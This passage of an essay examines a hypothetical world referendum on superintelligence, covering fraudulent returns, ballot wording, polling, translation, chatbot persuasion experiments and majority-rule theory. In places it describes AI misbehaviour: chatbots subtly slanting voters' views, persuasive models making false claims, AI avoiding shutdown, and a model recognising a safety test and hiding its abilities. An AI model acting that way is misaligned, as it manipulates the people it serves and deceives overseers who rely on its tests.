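Organisers could instead exclude suspect returns. They would have to set the rules in advance, because statistical arguments made after a vote rarely settle disputes over the result. *Elections in Russia, 1991-2008* (2016) recounts how, after Russia's constitutional referendum of 1993, a group of experts argued from odd patterns in the figures that turnout had not reached the required 50%. The constitution took effect anyway. It would be better to base the rules on conditions that observers can see, such as whether both sides could campaign, whether officials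 published every polling station's figures and whether auditors could open the ballot boxes.

But a government could exploit this rule too. If it expected its people to vote against its wishes, it could refuse the auditors, or cheat so obviously that the organisers had to throw out the whole country's votes.

The moral objection to excluding countries without free votes is that it silences people their rulers have already silenced. A Chinese citizen who opposes the government would lose the vote because of that government's conduct. Excluding every country that V-Dem classes as an autocracy would leave 26% of humanity, too few to call the vote a world referendum. It would also discard votes in which people defied their rulers. Military governments lost referendums in Uruguay in 1980 and in Chile in 1988, when 56% of voters refused Augusto Pinochet another eight years in power.

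The objection is strong against excluding countries by category, but much weaker against excluding fabricated results. Counting a false ballot does not help the person whose name is on it, and it gives the ruler another vote. The organisers should still account for the people whose ballots are excluded. They could treat those votes as missing and accept a result only if it would be the same however those people might have voted.

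A result can stand without the excluded countries if the winning side's lead is larger than the number of missing votes. If organisers excluded one country with 1.1 billion adults, about 660 million votes would be missing at 60% turnout. The other 4.8 billion adults would cast 2.88 billion votes, so the winning side would need a lead of about 23 percentage points, or roughly 61.5% to 38.5%, which is difficult but possible. If organisers excluded all the autocracies, about 2.5 billion votes would be missing and only about a billion would be cast, so no lead could be large enough.

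Researchers could survey a random sample of people in each excluded country and add the estimated result to the total. In a country of 1.1 billion adults with 60% turnout, if 10,000 people answered honestly, sampling error would usually shift the estimated lead by no more than about 13 million votes. Fear is a greater problem. If 5% of people gave the government's answer instead of their own, the estimated lead would be wrong by 66 million votes.

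A list experiment can reduce that fear. Researchers show half the sample a list of three political figures and ask only how many they support. The other half get the same list with the ruler added. If the average answer is 1.2 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, about 80% support the ruler, yet nobody has revealed their own opinion. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried this in Russia in 2015, their estimate of Putin's support came within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. That is reassuring about Russian surveys at the time, but a ten-point error would be far too large in a close world vote.

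Belarus shows how much independent evidence can add. Officially, Alexander Lukashenko won 80% of the vote in the 2020 presidential election. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020) attempts to estimate the real result from a messaging-app poll and street interviews, using a statistical model to correct for groups that answered too rarely. It also cites an analysis of official records covering 16% of the votes. These records gave Lukashenko 55% and his main opponent, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, 30%. Correcting for the most obvious ballot stuffing put them level at 45%. The records were not a random sample, so 45% is only a rough guide, but it makes the official 80% very hard to believe.

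But a survey would not give everyone in the excluded countries the right to take part. Some could vote unofficially, as Hong Kong's residents did in 2014, if they were willing to risk punishment.

The simplest remedy is to report each country's result separately, with a description of the conditions there, and to publish the world total both with and without the doubtful returns. This would suit an advisory vote, since readers could judge how far to trust a 99% yes. But if the vote is binding and the two totals give different outcomes, someone has to choose between them. A double majority would limit how much any one government could add to the result, but the organisers would still have to decide before polling day whether to accept a return of 1.08 billion votes that nobody outside the country could check.

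## What would voters be asked about AI, and could they judge it?

Even in a free and honest vote, the wording of the question could decide the outcome. Most Americans oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, but many of them would allow it once it was shown to be safe. Voters would also have to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet, and many would seek advice from chatbots made by the companies trying to build it.

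### Who has asked for public consent?

The best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and when the public has given its "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 more than 71,000 people had signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

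The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean a steady majority in opinion polls, a vote in national parliaments or a world referendum, and the public could be American or global. The vagueness probably helped attract signatories as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. But a government that wanted to lift the ban could not tell whether it had met the condition.

The launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre complaining that AI developers had never asked humanity for permission. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he added. The institute had surveyed 2,000 adults, all in the United States.

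*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats both conditions and adds that decisions about AI's role in transforming society "require democratic support". An ordinary act of parliament could satisfy that requirement. Its signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, though a personal signature doesn't commit the company.

Some petitions sound closer to a demand for a referendum. *We Did Not Consent*, posted on Change.org in October 2025, calls for a halt to human-level AI "until humanity agrees". It lists "referendum-style processes" alongside hearings and citizen juries, but would give a new global council the power to authorise or stop projects. In Britain, Woolley's parliamentary petition, *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, calls on the government to negotiate a ban with other governments and doesn't mention a popular vote. Most of these campaigners want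 public agreement but would leave the final decision to someone else.

### What companies and governments have promised

No major AI company or government appears to have promised to hold a public vote on superintelligence, or to obey one. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. Their proposal would give the public a say in how the systems behave, but it assumes someone will build them. They also argued that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult.

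In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. President Trump, who was elected, has rejected calls to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

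The companies have consulted the public on smaller matters. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes several of these exercises. In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and in 2025 it had an AI interview nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries. Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality. These exercises show that a company can question people worldwide very quickly. But the companies chose the subjects, and they did not ask participants in these exercises whether to build more powerful AI at all.

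### An assembly instead of a vote

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare. Everyone would rather share the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only for fear that someone else will leave first. If the stag is worth S to each hunter and the hare is worth H, staying makes sense when the chance that all the others stay is greater than H/S. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the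 hare is a temporary lead. Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need reassurance more than coercion. Inspectors would check that everyone kept the agreement, and a witness trusted by all sides would vouch for it.

This works only if every player prefers the shared slowdown. A government that expects to win the race, and to control what it builds, may prefer to keep the lead even if it is sure its rivals would stop. Trump's remark suggests that this is a real possibility. In that case, an assembly could do little except make it more embarrassing to refuse a slowdown.

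Landemore still sees a role for referendums. Her earlier essay proposes a quick consultation through AI chatbots, then online discussions between people, and finally national assemblies "ideally combined with referenda where possible". A global assembly would write the final text. She expects the text to have moral weight, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but no court to enforce it.

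### Three ways to ask the question

A world referendum on superintelligence could use at least three quite different questions:

- Should the building of superintelligence be permitted?
- Should governments lift a ban on superintelligence once experts agree that it is safe?
- Should someone build superintelligence if it has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of ending disease and poverty?

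The first question is the simplest, but it does not specify the safeguards. The second sets a condition but does not specify which experts would decide or how many would have to agree. It also assumes a ban already exists.

The Future of Life Institute's own survey shows how much this difference could matter. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 64% of Americans opposed developing "superhuman AI" under current conditions. This included 30% who said nobody should ever develop it, while the other 34% would accept it after proof that it was safe. Another 16% were content with development under current conditions, and the rest were ambivalent or unsure.

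| Answer in the survey | Share | Likely vote on "permit it?" | Likely vote on "lift the ban once it is safe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% | No | No |
| Only once proven safe | 34% | No | Yes |
| Develop it under current conditions | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| Ambivalent or unsure | 20% | Unclear | Unclear |

Excluding the last group, the first question would lose 80% to 20% and the second would win about 62% to 38%, even though nobody had changed their mind. Real voters would be less consistent, and some of the 34% might vote no on both because they doubted the proof would ever come. But the gap is so wide that both campaigns would fight hard over the wording.

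The third question states the stakes most plainly, but it depends on a probability nobody can check. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has put it far below 1%. Printing either figure on the ballot would give one side a large advantage. The wording could also change the result. A 10% risk to 8.3 billion people can be described as an average of 830 million deaths or as "a 90% chance of success", and the two descriptions could easily produce different votes.

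For *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When people were told that the certain option would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they were told that 400 would die, which is the same result, only 22% did.

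### How far the answers move

Recent American polls show a similar effect. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast. The lowest and highest figures came from polls taken about a week apart. CBS News and YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of development, and 55% said slow down or stop. Quinnipiac University added the words "until their safety can be evaluated" to both options, and 77% chose one of them. The share who wanted a complete stop was 12% in the first poll and 30% in the second. Differences between the pollsters' samples may explain some of the 22-point gap, but sampling error alone would very rarely produce one that large.

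A poll can also combine several questions in one. Austin cites a survey in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Some may have cared mainly about a data centre near their home.

In Britain, ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence. ControlAI campaigns for such limits, and YouGov carried out the polling. According to the technology site BGR, YouGov's work for the group also found that 60% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans and 87% supported a law making developers prove their systems safe before release. Yet in a survey from the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, a ban on new AI research was the only policy tested that more Britons thought bad than good.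 In the same survey, only 21% thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. Britons therefore react very differently to "AI research" and "superintelligence", although much of the research leads towards superintelligence.

The options offered also affect how people answer. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that most Australians surveyed preferred a balance between safety and innovation to either strict or minimal rules. When the researchers removed the balanced option, 69% chose strict rules.

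Opinion also varies between countries. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 62% of French people saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The shares were clearly lower in Germany and Spain. Gallup nevertheless found more positive than negative feelings about AI in general in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The two results are compatible, since a person can like chatbots and still fear superintelligence.

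Many people have no firm view of AI. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave neutral or "don't know" answers about its merits (Dessewffy, 2026, *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*). A campaign could move these people in either direction, so current polls are a poor forecast of a vote.

The polls described here that ask about building superintelligence come from the United States and Britain, which have less than 6% of the world's adults. They also mostly ask about national policy. Someone who opposes a national ban because China would keep building AI might support a ban that included China, so a world referendum might get a larger vote against superintelligence than these polls suggest.

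### One question in thousands of languages

The word "superintelligence" is unfamiliar to many English speakers and would be hard to translate. The usual Chinese term, *chaoji zhineng*, contains the word *zhineng*, which also appears in the Chinese for "smartphone" and "smart home", so some voters might think the question was about better household appliances. A translator could add an explanation, but mentioning loss of control would favour a no vote, and mentioning medical research would favour a yes.

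Even expert translation between two languages can create a lasting dispute. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version says *des territoires occupés*, which can mean "from *the* occupied territories", and governments have argued ever since about whether the resolution covers all the territories.

Organisers could test a translation on bilingual people, randomly giving half the original and half the translation. If the groups answered differently, the translation would probably be biased. But with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points. To detect a one-point bias reliably, they would need at least 19,000 people per group for every pair of languages. Many small languages don't have that many speakers who also read English. Small biases in those languages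 would hardly affect the world total, but a one-point bias in Mandarin or Hindi could move millions of votes.

### Who would write the question?

Some countries have an official body that tests referendum questions. Before Scotland's independence vote in 2014, the Scottish government proposed to ask, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The UK's Electoral Commission found that "Do you agree" could nudge people towards yes, and the government dropped those words. No equivalent body has authority over a world referendum.

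Choosing which options to leave off a ballot gives its author even more power than choosing the words. In 1999, polls suggested that most Australians wanted to replace the monarchy with a republic, but many of them wanted to elect the president themselves. The ballot offered only a president chosen by parliament, and 55% voted no. The American survey suggests that a conditional ban on superintelligence would beat either a permanent ban or immediate permission in a head-to-head vote, since people at each extreme would probably prefer it to the other extreme. Supporters of either extreme would therefore have a good reason to keep the conditional ban off the ballot.

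AI companies would have a strong claim to help draft the question, because a workable one needs a technical definition of what it forbids, but their help could also limit voters' choice. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council, including 100 ordinary people, that would choose three "constitutions", sets of principles to govern how AI models behave. Some of the candidates would come from the leading AI laboratories. The council could not draft its own, so it would have to choose three even if it disliked them all.

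### Can voters judge the risk?

To answer well, voters would need an idea of what superintelligence is likely to do and a view of how much danger is worth accepting for its benefits. Most people cannot estimate the danger for themselves, and the experts disagree about it. But experts have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues for this reason that assemblies are very well suited to deciding how much risk a society will accept. The argument also applies to a referendum, but less strongly, because most voters would not spend days hearing evidence.

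The 2025 American survey included a quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also more enthusiastic about some of the benefits. Learning about AI may make people more cautious, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, which favored people who already saw AI as dangerous. Also, 52% of people who worked in AI, and presumably knew the technology better than most, supported unrestricted development.

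Survey respondents ranked international scientific organisations and national regulators highest when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Some voters may therefore doubt that a referendum is the right way to decide. Members of France's 2019–2020 citizens' convention on climate had similar doubts, and mostly declined President Macron's offer to put their proposals to a referendum. In the interview *Politics Without Politicians*, Landemore attributes this partly to their lack of trust in their fellow citizens.

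### How well can chatbots persuade?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that a short conversation can change political opinions substantially. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain each talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that the models had not tried to persuade.

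The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The best instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

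Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use many facts, about 62% of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the average. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not have that effect. Accuracy probably fell because a model that makes more claims runs out of accurate ones.

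*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims. If each side had a chatbot, their effects might therefore not cancel out.

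Lin and colleagues also tested a real referendum question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, and again found large effects. Voters have no party label to rely on when a proposal is unfamiliar, which may make them easier to persuade, and the same would be true of a vote on superintelligence.

Both studies probably overstate what chatbots would achieve in a campaign. Researchers paid the participants, who stayed for the whole conversation, and no opponent interrupted. Voters can close the chat window, and a change on a rating scale doesn't always change a vote. But the models tested were much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small, freely available model until it was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so rules for only the largest companies would not stop a determined campaign from using a persuasive chatbot.

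### Learning about AI from AI companies

Voters often get information from people with an interest in the result, including newspaper owners and political parties. But a referendum on superintelligence would be unusual because a large part of the electorate would be getting private advice from the product under debate. By Landemore's figures, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's and Meta's assistants each had about as many.

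Suppose 600 million ChatGPT users voted in the close referendum described earlier, in which yes led by 26.4 million votes out of 3.3 billion. Switching just over 2.2% of those users from yes to no would reverse the result. OpenAI could attempt this without lying, by having the model mention cures before dangers, or describe a ban as "extreme" and permission as "careful development". Each conversation would look reasonable, and outsiders would see the pattern only by comparing thousands of them.

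The slant might not be deliberate. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found that 25 leading models often had more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, and were in some cases more secular or individualist than any society. Even a small bias can influence users. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. Those people were more likely to argue for that answer and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

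AI companies don't all want the same result, which gives voters some protection. Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called for an international slowdown. A company behind in the race might also prefer a ban to a rival's victory. Still, voters would be badly served if their view of superintelligence depended on which AI app they used.

Organisers could require companies to give independent auditors access to their models before the campaign. The auditors would put the same questions to each model many times, in many languages, and publish the answers. This would catch crude bias, but a company could change its model the next day, so the audits would have to continue until polling day. They would also miss many private campaigns, such as the one imagined in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, in which thousands of invented citizens argue online for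 a proposal that passes with 58% of the vote.

### Using AI to inform voters

The same abilities could help voters if the facts the AI gives are true, because the experiments found that people respond to facts and evidence. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot could also explain the ballot in a language that has no newspapers and, unlike a printed leaflet, answer follow-up questions.

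AI can also help people discuss the question with each other. In a 2024 study led by Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind, an AI read the opinions of small groups in Britain and wrote statements that all members might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that such tools could let more people deliberate than the tens or hundreds who fit into an ordinary assembly.

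Tang describes an online deliberation with 44 tables of ten people, where an AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and cut off interruptions after five seconds. Each table had to find something that all its members could accept, so the most drastic proposals were dropped. That is a sensible way to write rules for advertising or social media, but a complete ban on superintelligence and unrestricted development are both drastic proposals. A process that filters out both would tend to produce a conditional ban, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

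A few hundred people could study the question in depth and report their conclusions to the other voters. Oregon tried this on a small scale in 2010, when a panel of 24 citizens examined a proposal for longer prison sentences and rejected it by 21 to 3. The state printed the panel's reasons in the official voters' pamphlet, but voters passed the proposal with 57% of the vote. Many had probably never read the panel's page, though others may have read it and disagreed. A panel on superintelligence would also need evidence from the AI companies, which control access to the most advanced models.

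## Could a simple majority of humans authorize an irreversible choice about AI?

Suppose the organisers solve every problem described so far. Everyone votes freely, the count is honest, and voters know as much about superintelligence as anyone can. If 4 billion people cast valid votes and 2,000,000,001 of them say yes, slightly more voters want to permit superintelligence than to forbid it. That result may not give anyone the right to build it. Philosophers developed the main arguments for majority rule with ordinary laws in mind, which a later majority can repeal.

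### Why a majority usually decides

People who have to live together disagree about how to do it, and each would like the final say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, the philosopher Peter Singer sees voting as a fair compromise in which everyone gives that up in return for an equal say. This explains why votes should be equal, but not why just over half of them should be enough.

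In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Decisiveness: the rule always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
- Anonymity: only the number of votes on each side matters, not who cast them.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
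- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or a win for yes, and one more voter moves towards yes, then yes wins.

To prove this, suppose the votes are evenly split and some rule declares yes the winner. If everyone then switches sides, neutrality requires a win for no. But the number of votes on each side hasn't changed, so anonymity requires another win for yes. Yes and no can't both win, so an even split must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one extra yes vote then breaks the tie.

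May's theorem is useful because anyone who rejects majority rule for a particular decision has to reject at least one of the four conditions, though it does not show that majorities choose well. When only one of the two answers may be irreversible, the obvious condition to reject is neutrality, which requires a voting rule to treat both answers alike.

The political scientist Douglas Rae asked which rule people would choose if they didn't know what proposals would come up or who would support them. He concluded that simple majority rule gives the average person the best chance of getting the result they voted for, if each voter is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, whatever the others think. Michael Taylor proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969). In a group of three, a voter loses only when both others vote the opposite way, so each gets their way 75% of the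 time. If a proposal needed all three votes, that would fall to 62.5%.

The advantage shrinks as the group grows. With 4 billion voters of this kind, each would get their way about 50.0006% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Real opinion is seldom so evenly balanced, and a larger majority satisfies more people. But if the winning side led by one vote, barely more than half of voters would get their way.

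### Would the majority be right?

The French mathematician Condorcet offered a different argument in 1785. If a question has a correct answer and each voter is right more often than not, a majority of a large group is more likely to be right than any single member. For n independent voters, each right with probability p, the expected result lies about

z ≈ (2p − 1) × √n

standard deviations away from an even split. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, z is 2, and the majority is right about 98% of the time.

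| Independent voters | Chance the majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | The same if each is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,000,001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

A world electorate would therefore be almost certain to be right or almost certain to be wrong, depending on whether the typical voter's chance of being right is above or below 50%. Nobody knows which would be true for superintelligence, because voters have no record of judging such questions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that critics of democracy often cite votes in which people seem to have harmed their own interests, such as Brexit. It also argues that those who distrust decisions by experts should estimate how biased experts are and show that voters would do better.

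Condorcet's other assumption, independence, is even harder to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but they may still make the same mistake for the same reason. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared the same theories and saw the same bank balance sheets, which looked safe. Agreement among twenty of them was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who had formed their opinions independently.

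Statisticians have a simple formula for how much less. If ρ is the correlation between any two voters being right, then n voters are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces 10,001 voters to about 100, and their chance of being right falls from 98% to about 58%. Adding billions more voters hardly helps, because the number of independent opinions can't rise above 1/ρ, which is 100 in this case. The correlation in a vote on superintelligence could easily be higher, especially if a large part of the electorate asked the same few chatbots for advice.

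The philosopher David Estlund argues that democratic decisions must at least be better than random, since otherwise we could toss a coin. A majority with a 58% chance of being right passes that test, but few people would accept a 42% chance of error when their lives are at stake.

In the extreme case, which Dietrich and Christian List analyse in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, extra jurors can't compensate for misleading evidence. Suppose the shared evidence is sound 90% of the time, and that 60% of voters judge correctly when it is sound but only 40% when it is misleading. Even in a very large electorate, the majority will be wrong about 10% of the time. AI safety tests might well mislead voters in this way. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, warns in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that a sufficiently capable model could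 recognise a test and hide what it can do, which would mislead every voter who relied on the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the idea that huge electorates are infallible but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to decide better than smaller ones. That is a reason to prefer a world vote to a decision by five company directors, who also share most of their assumptions. But the theorems apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a superintelligence would escape control. The question of how much danger is worth accepting for a cure for cancer may have no correct answer, so we can't rely on the theorems to show whether a majority has weighed the two properly.

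### When some people have more to lose

Rae and Taylor assumed that every voter who loses is equally disappointed. But if 51 people each gain 1 from a proposal and 49 each lose 10, a simple majority approves it, although the total loss is almost ten times the gain. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that majority rule is still the best choice in many settings where people don't know in advance which side they will be on or how much they will care. When people's preferences are correlated, however, another rule can be better for everyone. Preferences in a vote on superintelligence would probably be highly correlated, since the same machine would help or harm billions of people at once.

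One reply is that people who care more are more likely to vote. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, a simple majority in a large election picks the option with the greater total benefit. In one of its examples, the side with more at stake votes at nine times the rate of the other side and wins. The argument depends on voters weighing the effort of voting against their chance of affecting the result. In a world referendum that chance would be practically zero, so most people who voted would do so out of habit or duty, or to express a view. How hard it is to vote also varies with income and distance, so a farmer who would lose a day's pay may stay home despite caring a great deal.

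Organisers could instead weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter, a rule Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. They also discuss Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power, which people could divide among many decisions as they liked. That proposal doesn't work for a world referendum, which has only one question.

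Weighting votes by stakes has a worse problem, because the weights depend on the same questions the voters disagree about. Everyone has a life to lose, but a healthy 20-year-old may have sixty years ahead, while someone with terminal cancer might have a few months to lose and decades to gain. To set the weights, an official would have to know how likely superintelligence is to cure cancer and how likely it is to kill the 20-year-old.

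### No second chance for the losers

Losers in a democracy usually accept the result partly because they may win next time. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, treats this possibility as a necessary condition for legitimate majority rule, and quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's claim that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae distinguishes between repealing a law and undoing its consequences. A parliament that regrets nuclear power can close the reactors, but people will have to guard the waste for ten thousand years. Voters who withdraw permission for superintelligence could likewise be too late to undo its consequences.

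People disagree about where the point of no return lies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that puts it at the moment when someone activates a superintelligence before working out how to give it the right goals. On this view, nobody could ever regain control of the system or change its goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) also considers a slower process, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, and gradually lose the means to challenge those decisions or take them back. Humans might end up numerous and rich but with no influence over their future. Voters would have many chances to change course during this slower process, but they might not recognise the last one.

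A permanent result also breaks the compromise that Singer describes, because the losers give up their claim and never get another turn. Political theorists worry about persistent minorities, groups that lose vote after vote. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that members of such groups lack equal political power even though they have equal votes. An irreversible yes would put everyone who voted no in a persistent minority after a single defeat.

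Democracies often make irreversible decisions, such as going to war, flooding valleys for dams and letting species die out, and a majority that could never do anything permanent could do very little. But the survivors of a war, which Andrae calls the most extreme example, can still vote out the government that started it, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would end elections as well. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who may vote, but that the logic of democracy itself limits what they may vote on. Many philosophers think, for example, that a majority may not abolish a minority's voting rights, so it would be strange if it could put everyone's at risk.

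A supporter of superintelligence could reply that a people may choose its rulers, and that John Locke thought a majority could even choose a monarchy. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) tests theories of political legitimacy against rule by a superintelligence. Thomas Christiano's theory, for example, requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that people can recognise, which would be hard if nobody could follow the ruler's reasoning. Subjects have overthrown many kings, but a superintelligent ruler would be much harder to remove. All of this assumes that a yes vote would lead to a loss of control, which many yes voters would deny. The argument from irreversibility is stronger the more likely that loss is.

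### Can a majority consent for everyone?

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to open and offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but would have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. If five passengers shared the taxi and three of them wanted to jump, hardly anyone would say that the other two had agreed to the risk.

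Locke argued in 1690 that people who lose a vote are still bound by it, because anyone who consents to join a political society also consents to majority rule within it. A group that needed unanimity could never act. But nobody has consented to join a world political society. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that most people haven't consented to their own state either, because staying in a country counts as consent only if people know that it does and could refuse without terrible consequences. This is a serious problem for national governments, and a worse one for a world vote on AI, because some citizens can leave their country but nobody can move away from Earth to avoid a superintelligence.

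Locke also limited what a majority could do. He held that people can give a government only the powers they have themselves, and that nobody has an arbitrary power to destroy their own life or anyone else's. So on his principles, even a world society founded by unanimous consent could not gamble with its members' lives as it pleased.

Other writers reach similar limits without Locke's theory of consent. Philippe Urfalino argues that a majority can bind a minority only in a body whose members deliberate together, and only if the stakes are limited. A worldwide vote on an irreversible choice about AI might meet neither condition. *When Should the Majority Rule* describes a broad consensus that individual rights, such as civil liberties, must always be protected from majorities. The right not to be killed presumably deserves at least as much protection as freedom of the press.

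The American philosopher Robert Nozick made a case against majority rule with a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A slave owner hands his power to 10,000 of his slaves, who decide by majority vote what the one remaining slave may do. Eventually they let that slave vote too. Nozick asks at which step the person stopped being a slave. One vote among 10,001 gives that person almost no control over their own life, and each voter in a world referendum would have a far smaller share of the vote.

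But Nozick also saw that risk is a problem for anyone who believes in strong rights. If killing someone violates their rights, a one in a million chance of killing them might too, and Nozick found no clear place to draw the line. He explored allowing some risky activities as long as the people responsible compensate their victims. That can work when a factory damages a neighbour's roof, but not after human extinction, when nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

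### Every policy risks lives, and so does delay

Taken literally, the taxi argument would also rule out ordinary policies that put people at risk without their consent. A government that raises the speed limit will kill some people who voted against it, but if each of them had a veto, there would be no roads. Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, concedes that informed consent in the medical sense can't govern large projects, because giving everyone a veto would stop every project that affects many people. Without that veto, some people bear risks they didn't consent to. Häggström nevertheless thinks AI companies need collective consent from a well-informed public, through elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue.

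The size of the risk then becomes the main issue. Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of disaster, which is far smaller than the risk of crossing a street. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and set his own at 2%. Häggström points out that such a risk adds up if it applies to each new model. At 2% each, the chance of surviving 35 releases is about 49%. A voter who accepts a 2% risk should therefore want to know whether a yes vote permits one superintelligence or any number of them.

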